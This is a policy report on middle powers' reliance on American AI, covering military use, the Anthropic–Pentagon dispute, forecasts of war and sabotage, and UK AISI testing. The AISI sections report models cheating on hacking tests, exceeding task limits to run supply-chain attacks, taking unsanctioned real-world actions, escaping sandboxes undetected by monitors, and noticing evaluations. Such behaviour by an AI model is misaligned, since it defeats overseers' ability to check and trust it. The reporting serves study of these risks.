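In this war, a data centre on a Gulf state's own soil was a target, though it had looked like protection against a foreign cut-off. *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (Arab News, 2026) reports that Amazon helped customers move to its servers in other parts of the world. Moving would keep a ministry's systems running but put its data under another country's law. To keep its systems both running and under its control, an army needs several protected sites, or an agreement with an ally to host them in an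 emergency.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The developer of an American model and the US government negotiate the rules on its use in war. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the company designated a supply-chain risk. The formal decision came on 3 March, four days after he announced it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Tech Policy Press reports that OpenAI moved within hours to take Anthropic's place.

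Anthropic sued under two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled under one that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully, but on 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), two pieces of evidence persuaded the judges. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had told the Pentagon that an operation it might carry out would breach the company's terms of use. The appeals court held that the government did not have to show bad intent.

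The case was still open in late November. The administration had urged the full court not to rehear it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), but Morse thought a rehearing was likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The Pentagon argues that a model that might refuse orders during an operation is a risk to the US military. Whatever the full court decides, that argument applies at least as well to foreign armies, such as Canada's or Japan's. The Pentagon could exclude the supplier and turn to an American competitor, but Canada or Japan would probably have to choose another foreign company. As Tech Policy Press points out, they would also lack the recourse to American courts that Anthropic has.

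The limits could also become looser without the buyer's agreement. Tech Policy Press cites reports that Anthropic's guidelines for classified military use will differ from those for its standard products. A country that chose Claude because of its limits on autonomous weapons would have no say in those guidelines. It could still forbid such uses in its own orders, which is more reliable than depending on a supplier's terms. But its orders could not guarantee that a model would do a lawful task that the developer had trained it to refuse.

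### The Minab school strike

Military AI can also be unsafe when a country has full control over its supplier. On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong, based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry.

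The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and new entrances separated it from the base, and by 2018 there was a football pitch. One American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main targeting database. The database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility, and staff loaded the site, along with other possible targets, into Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for planning and coordinating operations. The system's recommended targets for the first day included the school.

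Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to the officials, some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. After the strike, the company added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said they had already caught some anomalies.

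Human checks had also weakened. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by roughly 90 per cent, and the one at Central Command from ten people to one. None of the remaining staff reviewed the Minab site before the strike. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) stresses that available reporting doesn't show that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. Retired general David Petraeus said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had not yet published its inquiry, which might settle AI's role, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). No one outside the inquiry can say whether the same staff, working as fast without Maven,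 would have made the same mistake.

If the officials' account is right, the staff misunderstood what their software checked, even though it came from a domestic company that employed former senior officers and had people working at Central Command's headquarters. A foreign buyer would usually have less contact with the developer and could misunderstand more, but it could also make the same mistake with software built in its own country.

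### Whether a domestic system would be safer

Armies can reasonably argue that a good foreign system is safer than a poor domestic one, and Ukraine's experience supports this. Early in the war, the American satellite internet service Starlink kept the army and the government connected when Russia destroyed or jammed other means of communication. Vadym Prystaiko, Ukraine's ambassador to Britain until 2023, told Reuters that "the whole state was preserved".

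OneWeb, the European alternative to Starlink owned by the French company Eutelsat, would have served Ukraine worse. According to IRTAFAX's *Союзники США шукають альтернативи Starlink після обмежень для України*, OneWeb has about 650 satellites, compared with more than 11,000 for Starlink. Its terminals are also heavier and use more power, which makes them hard to use at the front. An eleven-day interruption was dangerous, but using a much weaker network throughout the war would probably have led to more deaths.

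The same reasoning applies to AI that identifies targets, since a less accurate model would mistake more civilians for soldiers. Chatham House also judges fully homegrown AI economically and practically unrealistic for Britain, even where national security would favour it.

This is a good argument against replacing the best foreign systems, but it doesn't justify relying on one alone. A domestic tool can be much weaker than the system it checks and still be useful. Finding the Minab error required only a comparison of an old database entry with recent images, not a frontier model, and an analyst had partly made that comparison in 2019. A middle power could run such a check on its own machines, and keep a slower communications link in case the main one fails.

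### Testing, audit rights and fallback systems

Testing would be the most useful investment against faults that a buyer cannot see. An army could put deliberate errors into a practice target list, such as a school recorded as a barracks, and count how many the software and its operators catch. It could also ask a model to carry out lawful but violent tasks and record which ones it refuses. Repeating the tests after each update would show whether the model had become less accurate or changed what it refuses. Military testing would probably cost more than civilian testing because it needs secret data and its own specialists. Part of the money should pay for people who review targets, since Central Command had the software at Minab but only one civilian-protection specialist.

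Audit rights make this testing possible. A useful contract would state which checks the software performs and which it leaves to the user, a division that staff at Central Command apparently misunderstood. It would also let the buyer delay an update until its own testers had approved it, and keep records of the system's recommendations and the data behind them so that investigators could reconstruct a wrongful strike. These terms are easy to write, but a small customer may struggle to get them, so middle powers that buy the same system could ask for them together. No contract would have prevented the June export order or a decision in the White House to slow down Starshield.

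Only fallback systems help with that, but they are by far the most expensive of the three. Canada has a CA$2.3 billion contract for Telesat's Lightspeed satellites, but global service will not start until about early 2028 (Krištopaitytė, 2026, *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup*). The EU's planned network, IRIS², will cost about $17.5 billion, with first launches in 2029, according to IRTAFAX. Europe also has nothing equivalent to the American satellites that detect missile launches (The Straits Times, 2026, *As Ukraine struggles with Starlink and US satellite data*). In the same week as the Starshield limit, Ukraine said it had received no warning of Russian ballistic missile attacks on two successive nights.

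Poland pays for several military and commercial satellite systems, including Starlink. Its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, told Reuters that a country at war wants duplicated systems, so that it can use one if the other fails. But a second system has to work with the army's equipment, and Starlink terminals cannot connect to OneWeb, another satellite network. An army that bought access to a second network without buying terminals and training crews on them would still have to cancel missions when the first network stopped working.

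## Forecasts of economic decline, conflict and sabotage

Economic collapse, war and sabotage caused by dependence on foreign AI are so far only forecasts. No country is publicly known to have started a war, sabotaged an AI developer or begun a weapons programme because it lacked its own AI. The forecasts are based on history and on assumptions about how fast AI will improve. Many concern superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every economically relevant field.

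Anton Leicht doubts that Europe can regulate American developers from outside, but he still thinks weak middle powers are a safety problem. He makes four claims:

1. Harm from misuse might appear first, and most dramatically, in middle powers. Their governments pay less attention to AI and may adopt defences too late, while criminals see their rich populations as targets for exploitation, terrorism and blackmail.
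2. A middle power cannot cushion mass job losses as the United States can, because the money moves from its own workers to American developers that it cannot easily tax.
3. An uneven spread of AI can set off wars. A state may attack because it thinks its advantage is temporary, or because it thinks its chance to compete is running out.
4. States that feel threatened enough may try to halt AI development, using whatever hold they have over the chip supply chain, even at ruinous cost to themselves.

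### Misuse

The claim about misuse depends least on future progress, since attackers have already used DeepSeek's models against South Korean banks and organisations elsewhere. But nobody has shown that AI-assisted attacks cost middle powers more, relative to the size of their economies, than they cost the United States. If the losses are similar, Leicht is wrong on this point.

Leicht's premise about inattentive governments fits some countries better than others. Britain has already tried frontier models on its own code, while most European cyber agencies had little early contact with Anthropic. He also sees an opportunity. Governments that cannot control the models have to pay for defences instead, and he thinks rearmament gives those in Europe and East Asia a budget and a political reason to do so.

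### Jobs, taxes and national decline

In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht explains how job losses could become a security problem. The United States could tax its AI developers to fund transfer payments or subsidised jobs, and AI would spread through its economy by default. A middle power could lose the jobs that AI can do from anywhere and still fail to adopt AI widely. It would then lack the revenue to support people out of work and the technical progress that might make up for their lost income. Leicht expects populism, disorder and mass migration to follow, and perhaps aggression. His examples are the fall of the Weimar Republic and Russia's recent conduct.

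*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about poorer countries, including some that Schwab and colleagues count as middle powers. Companies in rich countries moved telemarketing and IT services abroad because labour there was cheap, and they could now bring the work home and automate it. Robots could later let them do the same with factory work. Rich countries would lose jobs too, but poorer ones would also lose their main advantage in world trade.

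The weakest step is the assumption that most of the income goes to the developers. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a more hopeful possibility in which AI creates value only in combination with factories, skilled people, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States, and competition between developers keeps their prices low. Forethought does not count on this, and warns that the United States might by default end up producing 99 per cent of the world's output.

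Governments can also tax foreign AI services when customers buy them, as EU countries already do with value-added tax on imported software. American retaliation is the harder limit on such taxes, and the EU already risks it when it fines technology companies.

RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled competing blocs by the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. The gaps between blocs close under some assumptions and grow irreversibly under others. The leading AI speeds up its own improvement in some simulations, while in others wide use funds further investment. A middle power that adopts foreign AI quickly might therefore avoid the worst decline without owning a frontier model, although RAND stresses that many key factors remain deeply uncertain.

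History gives only partial support to the last step, from decline to aggression. Germany before 1933 had also lost a war and lived through hyperinflation and a depression. Japan's economy has grown very slowly since the early 1990s without the country becoming aggressive. Neither country fell behind as fast as Leicht envisions, with a growth gap of ten percentage points or more a year, compared with about three today. If two economies start out equal, a gap of three points makes one about a third larger than the other after ten years, while a gap of ten points makes it more than two and a half times as large. Only very fast AI progress could produce the larger gap. If middle powers bought their AI abroad and still kept pace with American growth, that would be strong evidence against the forecast.

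### Wars between lesser powers

States have often fought because they expected to become weaker. According to RAND, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, preventive attacks are most likely when a state expects a large shift in power to leave it exposed to a hostile rival and believes force is a cost-effective way to prevent this. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor fits both conditions, because Israel feared an Iraqi nuclear bomb and a single air raid could delay it.

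A middle power might fear American or Chinese dominance, but it could hardly consider an attack on either country cost-effective. Two hostile neighbours, one of which gets much better AI from a superpower, fit RAND's conditions more closely. A war between them would not require superintelligence. Maven has already made target planning much faster, and a state that expected its neighbour to have a comparable system next year would have a reason to attack this year.

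Abungu and colleagues add that AI could make existing wars larger, more frequent and more severe. They count more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in Africa in 2017. AI could aggravate conflicts like these, but their number is not evidence that an uneven spread of AI starts new ones.

Leicht worries that regional wars could disrupt supply chains and upset a shaky peace between the United States and China. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that research on AI and war deals almost entirely with great powers. It treats the effects of smaller wars on great-power conflict, terrorism and loss of control over AI as hypotheses to examine.

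Sarah Kreps, however, argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development could improve strategic stability. Leicht's argument would also be weaker if rivals could get similar military AI within months, for example from open-weight models, because neither would have much reason to hurry or to fear that the other would gain a lasting advantage.

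### The ControlAI and Conjecture scenarios

Two AI safety organisations, ControlAI and Conjecture, have worked out what might happen if states fail to agree on limits. Their scenario paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), reasons as follows:

1. Once AI can do the work that now holds back AI research, the best AI also improves fastest, so the leader's advantage keeps growing.
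2. A large enough advantage becomes overwhelming military power over every other state.
3. Superpowers will therefore race to reach that point first, with heavy state support.
4. The race ends in one of three ways: one superpower dominates the world, humans lose control of AI, or a superpower that is falling behind attacks while it still can.

War becomes more likely if the leader's progress is predictable or badly hidden, because the trailing side can then see that it is losing. In *The Three Filters*, a later and more personal essay, ControlAI employee Alex Amadori is very confident that a superpower facing defeat would commit open acts of war. If it could not reach a well-protected AI project, it might attack the electricity grid, back a coup or invade. Amadori also thinks it would be foolish to try to predict exactly how the losing side would react.

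Middle powers have few good options in these scenarios. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower by refusing to supply chips or equipment, but only until the superpower built its own supply chain, which would take a handful of years according to the paper. A nuclear-armed middle power could threaten to respond, but it would struggle to define what would trigger the threat, and it would have no smaller step to take first.

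That leaves what the paper calls "Vassal's Wager", allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins the AI race. The middle power benefits only if its patron wins, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war, and then respects the middle power's sovereignty when nothing compels it to.

Much of this follows if the first premise is true, and there is little evidence yet for or against it. If a lead compounds, the gap between the best models and the rest should widen, but open-weight models have been catching up in UK AISI's hacking tests. However, those tests covered only released models and one kind of task, and the premise is about a stage when AI does most of the research.

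In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht argues that the leading AI countries' power over others depends on whether AI is more useful for war or for the economy, how far the best models stay ahead of widely available ones, and whether advanced chips remain scarce. If AI mainly raises productivity, a leader profits by selling it widely, which gives middle powers access. Plentiful chips and a small gap between the best models and widely available ones would weaken the leaders' power further.

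The paper is less definite about what happens if progress levels off before AI can automate AI research. It warns that weaker AI could still undermine mutual assured destruction, under which no nuclear power can attack another without being destroyed itself. Companies based in the superpowers could also automate large parts of middle powers' economies, and those countries would then lose much of their diplomatic influence. This last danger resembles Leicht's tax argument and does not require superintelligence.

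### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

Since no middle power could stop such a race alone, ControlAI and Conjecture want middle powers to try together. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a binding agreement that could start without either superpower. Its members would join a system for verifying that nobody is building superintelligence. The rules could come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. That draft relies on the United States and China to lead and to bring in or restrain everyone else, whereas the middle-power coalition would put pressure on both.

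Members of the agreement would first restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider's research crossed agreed limits, members would respond with tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would set out in advance the response to each breach. All members would act at the same time, so that a superpower could not easily single out one of them for retaliation.

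These duties would begin only when the signatories accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world economic output and world population. The economic condition looks achievable in principle. *An Alliance of Middle-Power Democracies Led by a D7*, written by the former NATO secretary general Anders Fogh Rasmussen for the Alliance of Democracies, proposes a group of seven democracies with about 30 per cent of global output, though its purpose is much broader. The population condition is harder to meet because the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea and Canada together have only about 9 per cent of the world's people. The coalition would need India or several other populous countries, whose governments may have quite different reasons for wanting AI.

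As the coalition grew, staying outside would become more expensive. ControlAI and Conjecture hope that one superpower might eventually join to isolate the other, and that the last holdouts would follow. They concede that the plan depends on timing. A government that believes superintelligence is close might accept enormous losses for a chance at total victory, so even complete economic isolation might not stop it.

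They cite the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear proliferation as precedents for the trade restrictions. But Washington and Moscow supported both treaties, so the treaties show that states will accept such restrictions when the strongest powers want them. They are much weaker evidence that smaller states could impose restrictions on those powers.

### Objections and replies

Leicht praises the paper for being honest about what it would take to influence American and Chinese development from outside, but rejects the plan as unworkable because each member would have a great deal to gain by defecting. The United States could offer one government chips, access to models or military protection in return for leaving, and the remaining members would then face more of the retaliation. An online critic made the same point about American pressure on individual countries.

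One of the proposal's authors replied that this was a fair point, which the first version had not dealt with. The author suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave, but thought the coalition would ultimately need leaders who were convinced of the danger. The author argued that a government would be hard to tempt out of the coalition if it expected superintelligence to end its state even in the best case.

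*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) offers some indirect support, using game theory to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. But that argument is about states deciding whether to build superintelligence. A middle power tempted to leave the coalition would usually want cheaper chips or better relations with Washington, and it could hope that the other members would keep restraining the superpowers without it.

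Heavy penalties for leaving would also strengthen Leicht's objection that the plan has no off-ramps. A country that found the burden unbearable, or changed its government, would face the coalition's sanctions if it left and the superpowers' if it stayed. The 20 per cent threshold helps a little, because countries that sign bear little of the burden until others have joined, but it does not help afterwards, when the burden is greatest.

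Leicht's third objection is that threatening an ally could backfire. He describes the plan as a threat to sabotage critical digital infrastructure, but in ControlAI and Conjecture's own summary, the plan begins with trade measures and reserves self-defence for extreme cases. American politicians might not care much about the difference. Leicht expects them to see the plan as foreigners regulating the American economy without American voters' consent. He argues that open campaigns to constrain the United States from abroad have already made ordinary treaties harder to get. Middle powers that depend on American weapons and cloud services could also lose them, long before the coalition had slowed any AI project.

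The plan also lacks a sponsor. Gabriel Alfour, who co-wrote it, has written that a single G20 country could once have made a ban on superintelligence its priority, but that he now finds such leadership "quite unconceivable". A coalition might share the burden, but some government would still have to propose it and face the first American reaction.

### Sabotage and weapons of mass destruction

A state could also act without a coalition. Leicht suggests that a desperate European government might block exports by ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, and that more combative countries might sanction AI companies or sabotage data centres. Forethought suggests that, late in the AI race, middle powers demand kill switches that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke a promise of access to frontier AI.

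Most writing on such sabotage concerns great powers. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a 2025 argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states would use cyberattacks, or even physical strikes on data centres and power supplies, to stop a rival from building superintelligence alone. Supporters of the argument hope the threat would deter everyone from trying. A middle power might be able to carry out such an attack but would find it much harder to survive the response.

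Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf showed that data centres are vulnerable, but Iran was already at war with the United States and was not trying to halt AI development. Losing access to AI has not provoked anything similar. European politicians responded to the June shutdown mostly with industrial plans. That was a mild test, because the shutdown was short and did little economic damage. Leicht's fourth claim would look much weaker if governments reacted the same way to a cut-off lasting many months.

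A commenter in an online discussion of middle-power strategy suggested that states losing their sovereignty may turn to weapons of mass destruction. Such weapons, and systems that would launch them automatically if the state were destroyed, would probably cost much less than a national AI industry. They would also let a government avoid giving up some of its sovereignty to a coalition. The commenter thought this most likely if leaders feared domination by another state more than they feared AI killing everyone.

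South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops from the country, and later gave it up under American pressure. The case shows that an ally may seek its own deterrent when it doubts its protector, and that the protector can stop it, at least while the ally still needs its help.

Very fast AI progress would strengthen the motive to build nuclear weapons but make the weapons less reliable. Forethought advises middle powers to keep any ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, because it gives them bargaining power. But if AI could find hidden submarines or disable missiles before launch, a small new arsenal would probably lose its value before a large, well-protected one. A government might still build the weapons, out of fear or because it did not believe AI would advance that far, and its neighbours might then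 do the same.

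## The UK AI Security Institute

Testing foreign AI models is a far cheaper and less drastic response to dependence on them than embargoes or nuclear weapons. Britain probably spends more on this testing than any other middle power. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the AI Security Institute (AISI) as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

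### Budget, staff and legal position

The British government set up the institute after hosting the first AI safety summit in 2023. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from Safety Institute to Security Institute to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025).

In mid-2026 AISI had a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its annual budget is less than a fifth of what Abecassis and colleagues estimate the leading training run cost in 2025. The autumn Budget added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is nearly two years of funding at the existing rate.

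Other national institutes are much smaller. Canada founded its own in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or roughly a twelfth of AISI's budget each year. The US Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the predecessor of CAISI, the American government's testing centre. But budgets are a poor guide to influence. The White House lifted its limits on GPT-5.6 after CAISI had tested the model, whereas no developer has had to wait for AISI's test results.

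AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and developers give it access to their models voluntarily. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to require access, which AISI lacks, but has a much smaller testing staff.

Countries with fewer testers can use British methods. AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings and good practice with Australia's institute, and announced a collaboration with Germany in June. It has also published much of its testing software. But these tests are of little use without models to run them on, and each country has to ask the developers for access.

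### How AISI tests a model before release

Developers choose whether to offer AISI an unreleased model, and the US government may now get access first. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, a US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a formally voluntary government preview of models above a classified threshold before any other trusted partner sees them.

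AISI then receives a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, to measure what it can do, or with them left on, so that testers can try to break them. The tests cover whether a model can help with cyberattacks, manipulate people, carry out AI research by itself or evade attempts to control it, and whether it behaves as intended.

AISI shares its findings with the developer, which can fix problems before launch, and informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries. It publishes only some of its results. In December it published figures for a model code-named DERWENT without naming the developer, so a British company could be using that model without knowing how it had performed.

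AISI cannot delay a launch, order a repair or recall a model; those decisions belong to the developer. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September, and also examined whether the model would exceed its instructions in simulated security work. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people install. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3 per cent, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

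Astra often recognised the limits of the task in its reasoning and exceeded them anyway. It did so substantially less often when the testers told it that anything not listed was out of scope. A company that uses OpenAI's model for security work can add that sentence to its own instructions.

AISI's work on Fable 5 also shows the limits of testing before release. The institute examined the safeguards in the weeks before the launch, yet Amazon's researchers still found the jailbreak that led to the June order. AISI's earlier results suggest this was to be expected. Its staff took minutes to find a general jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Several hours of work will deter a casual user but not a state's hackers,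 and AISI's staff could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

### Hacking and cheating

AISI built a harder network test, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. Unlike the older 32-step simulation, it has no built-in path to the end. It imitates a company that does sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research domains. A model starts with a network connection but no login details, and has to take control of the research domain by recovering its administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password.

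Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. OpenAI had made GPT-5.6 generally available only in July. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168.

The result overstates the danger to a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, nobody was defending the network, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but it told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments, which they can do whether or not the United States lets them buy the models.

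AISI has also found that models cheat on its tests. In July it published results for five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking tasks with clear rules. All five broke the rules in some runs, from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. They searched the internet for answers or attacked systems outside the target, such as the one hosting them. When asked afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. AISI considers the rates lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cheating. A government that cannot check for cheating might believe an inflated score, or an agent's false report that it had finished a job properly.

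Testing can do harm too. AISI asked Anthropic's Mythos 5, running with internet access and without its cyber safeguards, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published its own account on 4 August and no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. A new institute that copied the British tests would need to pay for secure test environments as well as testers.

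### The December 2026 report on monitoring

Companies increasingly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions, the reasoning text it writes as it works, or both, and flags anything that looks wrong. In May 2026 AISI warned that this oversight was likely to erode. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) then used the institute's pre-release tests to track the properties that such monitoring depends on. They found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

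One such property is a model's need to write down its reasoning. The testers gave models mathematics problems without letting them show any working. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only problems that would take six. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are, not of how long the model took. A monitor that reads reasoning text will miss whatever a model can work out without writing.

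Recent models are also better at leaving out specific content when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often they leave content out without being asked. OpenAI's own tests show the same trend. Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In another experiment, AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15 per cent. But Mythos 5.2 refused the task in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught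 almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps, which suggests that a stronger sandbox can help a hospital or ministry running AI agents a good deal.

In 96 per cent of runs of one test, the same model considered whether it was being evaluated. That doesn't prove it behaved differently as a result, but it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence that the model will behave well in a hospital. AISI's work will become less informative if this continues, and its staff see no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves. According to ifeng, they still think monitoring is useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

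Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both acknowledged that their recent models are harder to monitor, so Britain could have learned of the problem without its own testers. AISI, which has no model to sell, adds a comparison of several companies' models on the same tests.

### Access in June and September 2026

AISI probably lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, although public accounts do not confirm this. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. According to *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026), the company had just 90 minutes to respond to the order, which left little time to arrange an exception for British testers. The exemptions granted on 26 June covered American organisations and their staff. Woodward and Rogoyski write that government users in allied countries lost access, but they do not name the institute.

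The loss would have done limited damage to AISI's work. The institute had already examined Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic's older models remained available, and the controls lasted less than three weeks. By early August, AISI had published its account of the Mythos 5 incident.

AISI lost access in a more targeted way in September. On the first of the month, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations but not to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An administration official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems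 first, and gave as a second reason that "they're American companies".

The White House had reversed the decision by 11 October, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which cites the Telegraph. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relays the same report and adds that the president's spokespeople and both companies did not immediately comment. The December results for a pre-release Mythos 5.2 confirm that testing resumed. But Britain got its access back as a favour, and the same office could withdraw it with another request.

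Without that favour, AISI could still buy access to models on public sale and download open-weight ones such as Kimi K3. It would lose the weeks of warning before a launch and the versions without safeguards, which produced the findings on Zero Energy and sandboxes. This loss would matter most for restricted models such as Mythos, which are not on public sale.

A British law could require companies to submit models for testing before selling them in the UK. AISI would then no longer depend on developers' goodwill, but it would still depend on the US government's, since an American company would obey an American export order over a British law. The law would still give developers a reason to press their own governments for an exemption from such an order, a reason they lack while testing is voluntary.

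### Grants for alignment research

AISI also pays outside researchers. In March 2025 it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for work on problems such as AI misuse and the failure of critical systems, according to the UK government. Its larger programme, the Alignment Project, funds research into making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In February 2026 it announced grants to its first 60 projects, and new partners brought the fund to £27 million, according to AISI. If the whole fund went to those 60 projects, they would average £450,000 each, enough for a small team for a few years.

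Partners provide part of the money, so Britain gets more research than it pays for. Foreign governments have much less control over this work, because researchers can do a lot of it on open-weight models or with mathematics alone. But American and Chinese developers still decide whether to use the results, and if they ignore a better training method, British hospitals will keep using models built without it.

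### Spending on resilience to misuse

Other parts of the Budget are meant to limit the damage when someone misuses AI. *Budget Bytes*, from the technology trade association techUK, lists more than £415 million for AI security in a package of over £700 million. This includes the £120 million for AISI, £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure, and £60 million for a "Cyber Shield" of defensive AI agents. Professional Security's *Budget comments* also lists £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents.

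Leicht makes the strongest case for this kind of spending. He expects dangerous capabilities to spread whatever middle powers do, so he wants their governments to speed up defensive technologies. A government can fund disease surveillance or faster software patching without American consent, and these measures also help against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics. The spread of open-weight models strengthens his argument, because testing a model before release doesn't protect against copies that attackers already have.

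Leicht acknowledges the objection that no middle power wants to pay for technology that lets American developers speed ahead. Better defences make each new model less dangerous to release, so British taxpayers would be covering a cost that the developers impose on others. American officials have linked release to defence, explaining both the June order and the September request by the need to secure government systems first.

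But in both cases the Americans were waiting for American systems. A developer in San Francisco seems unlikely to release a model sooner because British hospitals had patched their software. Even if one did, the British public would still be better off with the hospitals' software patched. The objection is stronger against AISI's free help with safeguards, which directly improves the companies' products. Britain could ask for something in return, such as guaranteed access for its testers.

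Resilience spending can also create new dependence. The £165 million for biosecurity includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in model credits, twice the government's contribution, but an American order could freeze those credits overnight. The other £65 million goes to pathogen surveillance and medical countermeasures, which would keep working without American models. The lab could reduce its exposure by practising its most urgent work on an open-weight model.

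### Neutral evaluators and verifiers

Middle powers might also use their testers on behalf of others. If the United States and China agreed to limit dangerous AI, neither would readily take the other's word that it was complying. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals run with Macroscopic Ventures, suggests that middle powers could independently evaluate models and act as neutral parties that verify agreements. The funders, whose advisers include Leicht and Yoshua Bengio, expected to give out around $10 million. The money is for researchers, writers and organisers to produce plans and expertise, so governments would have to pay for any inspectors.

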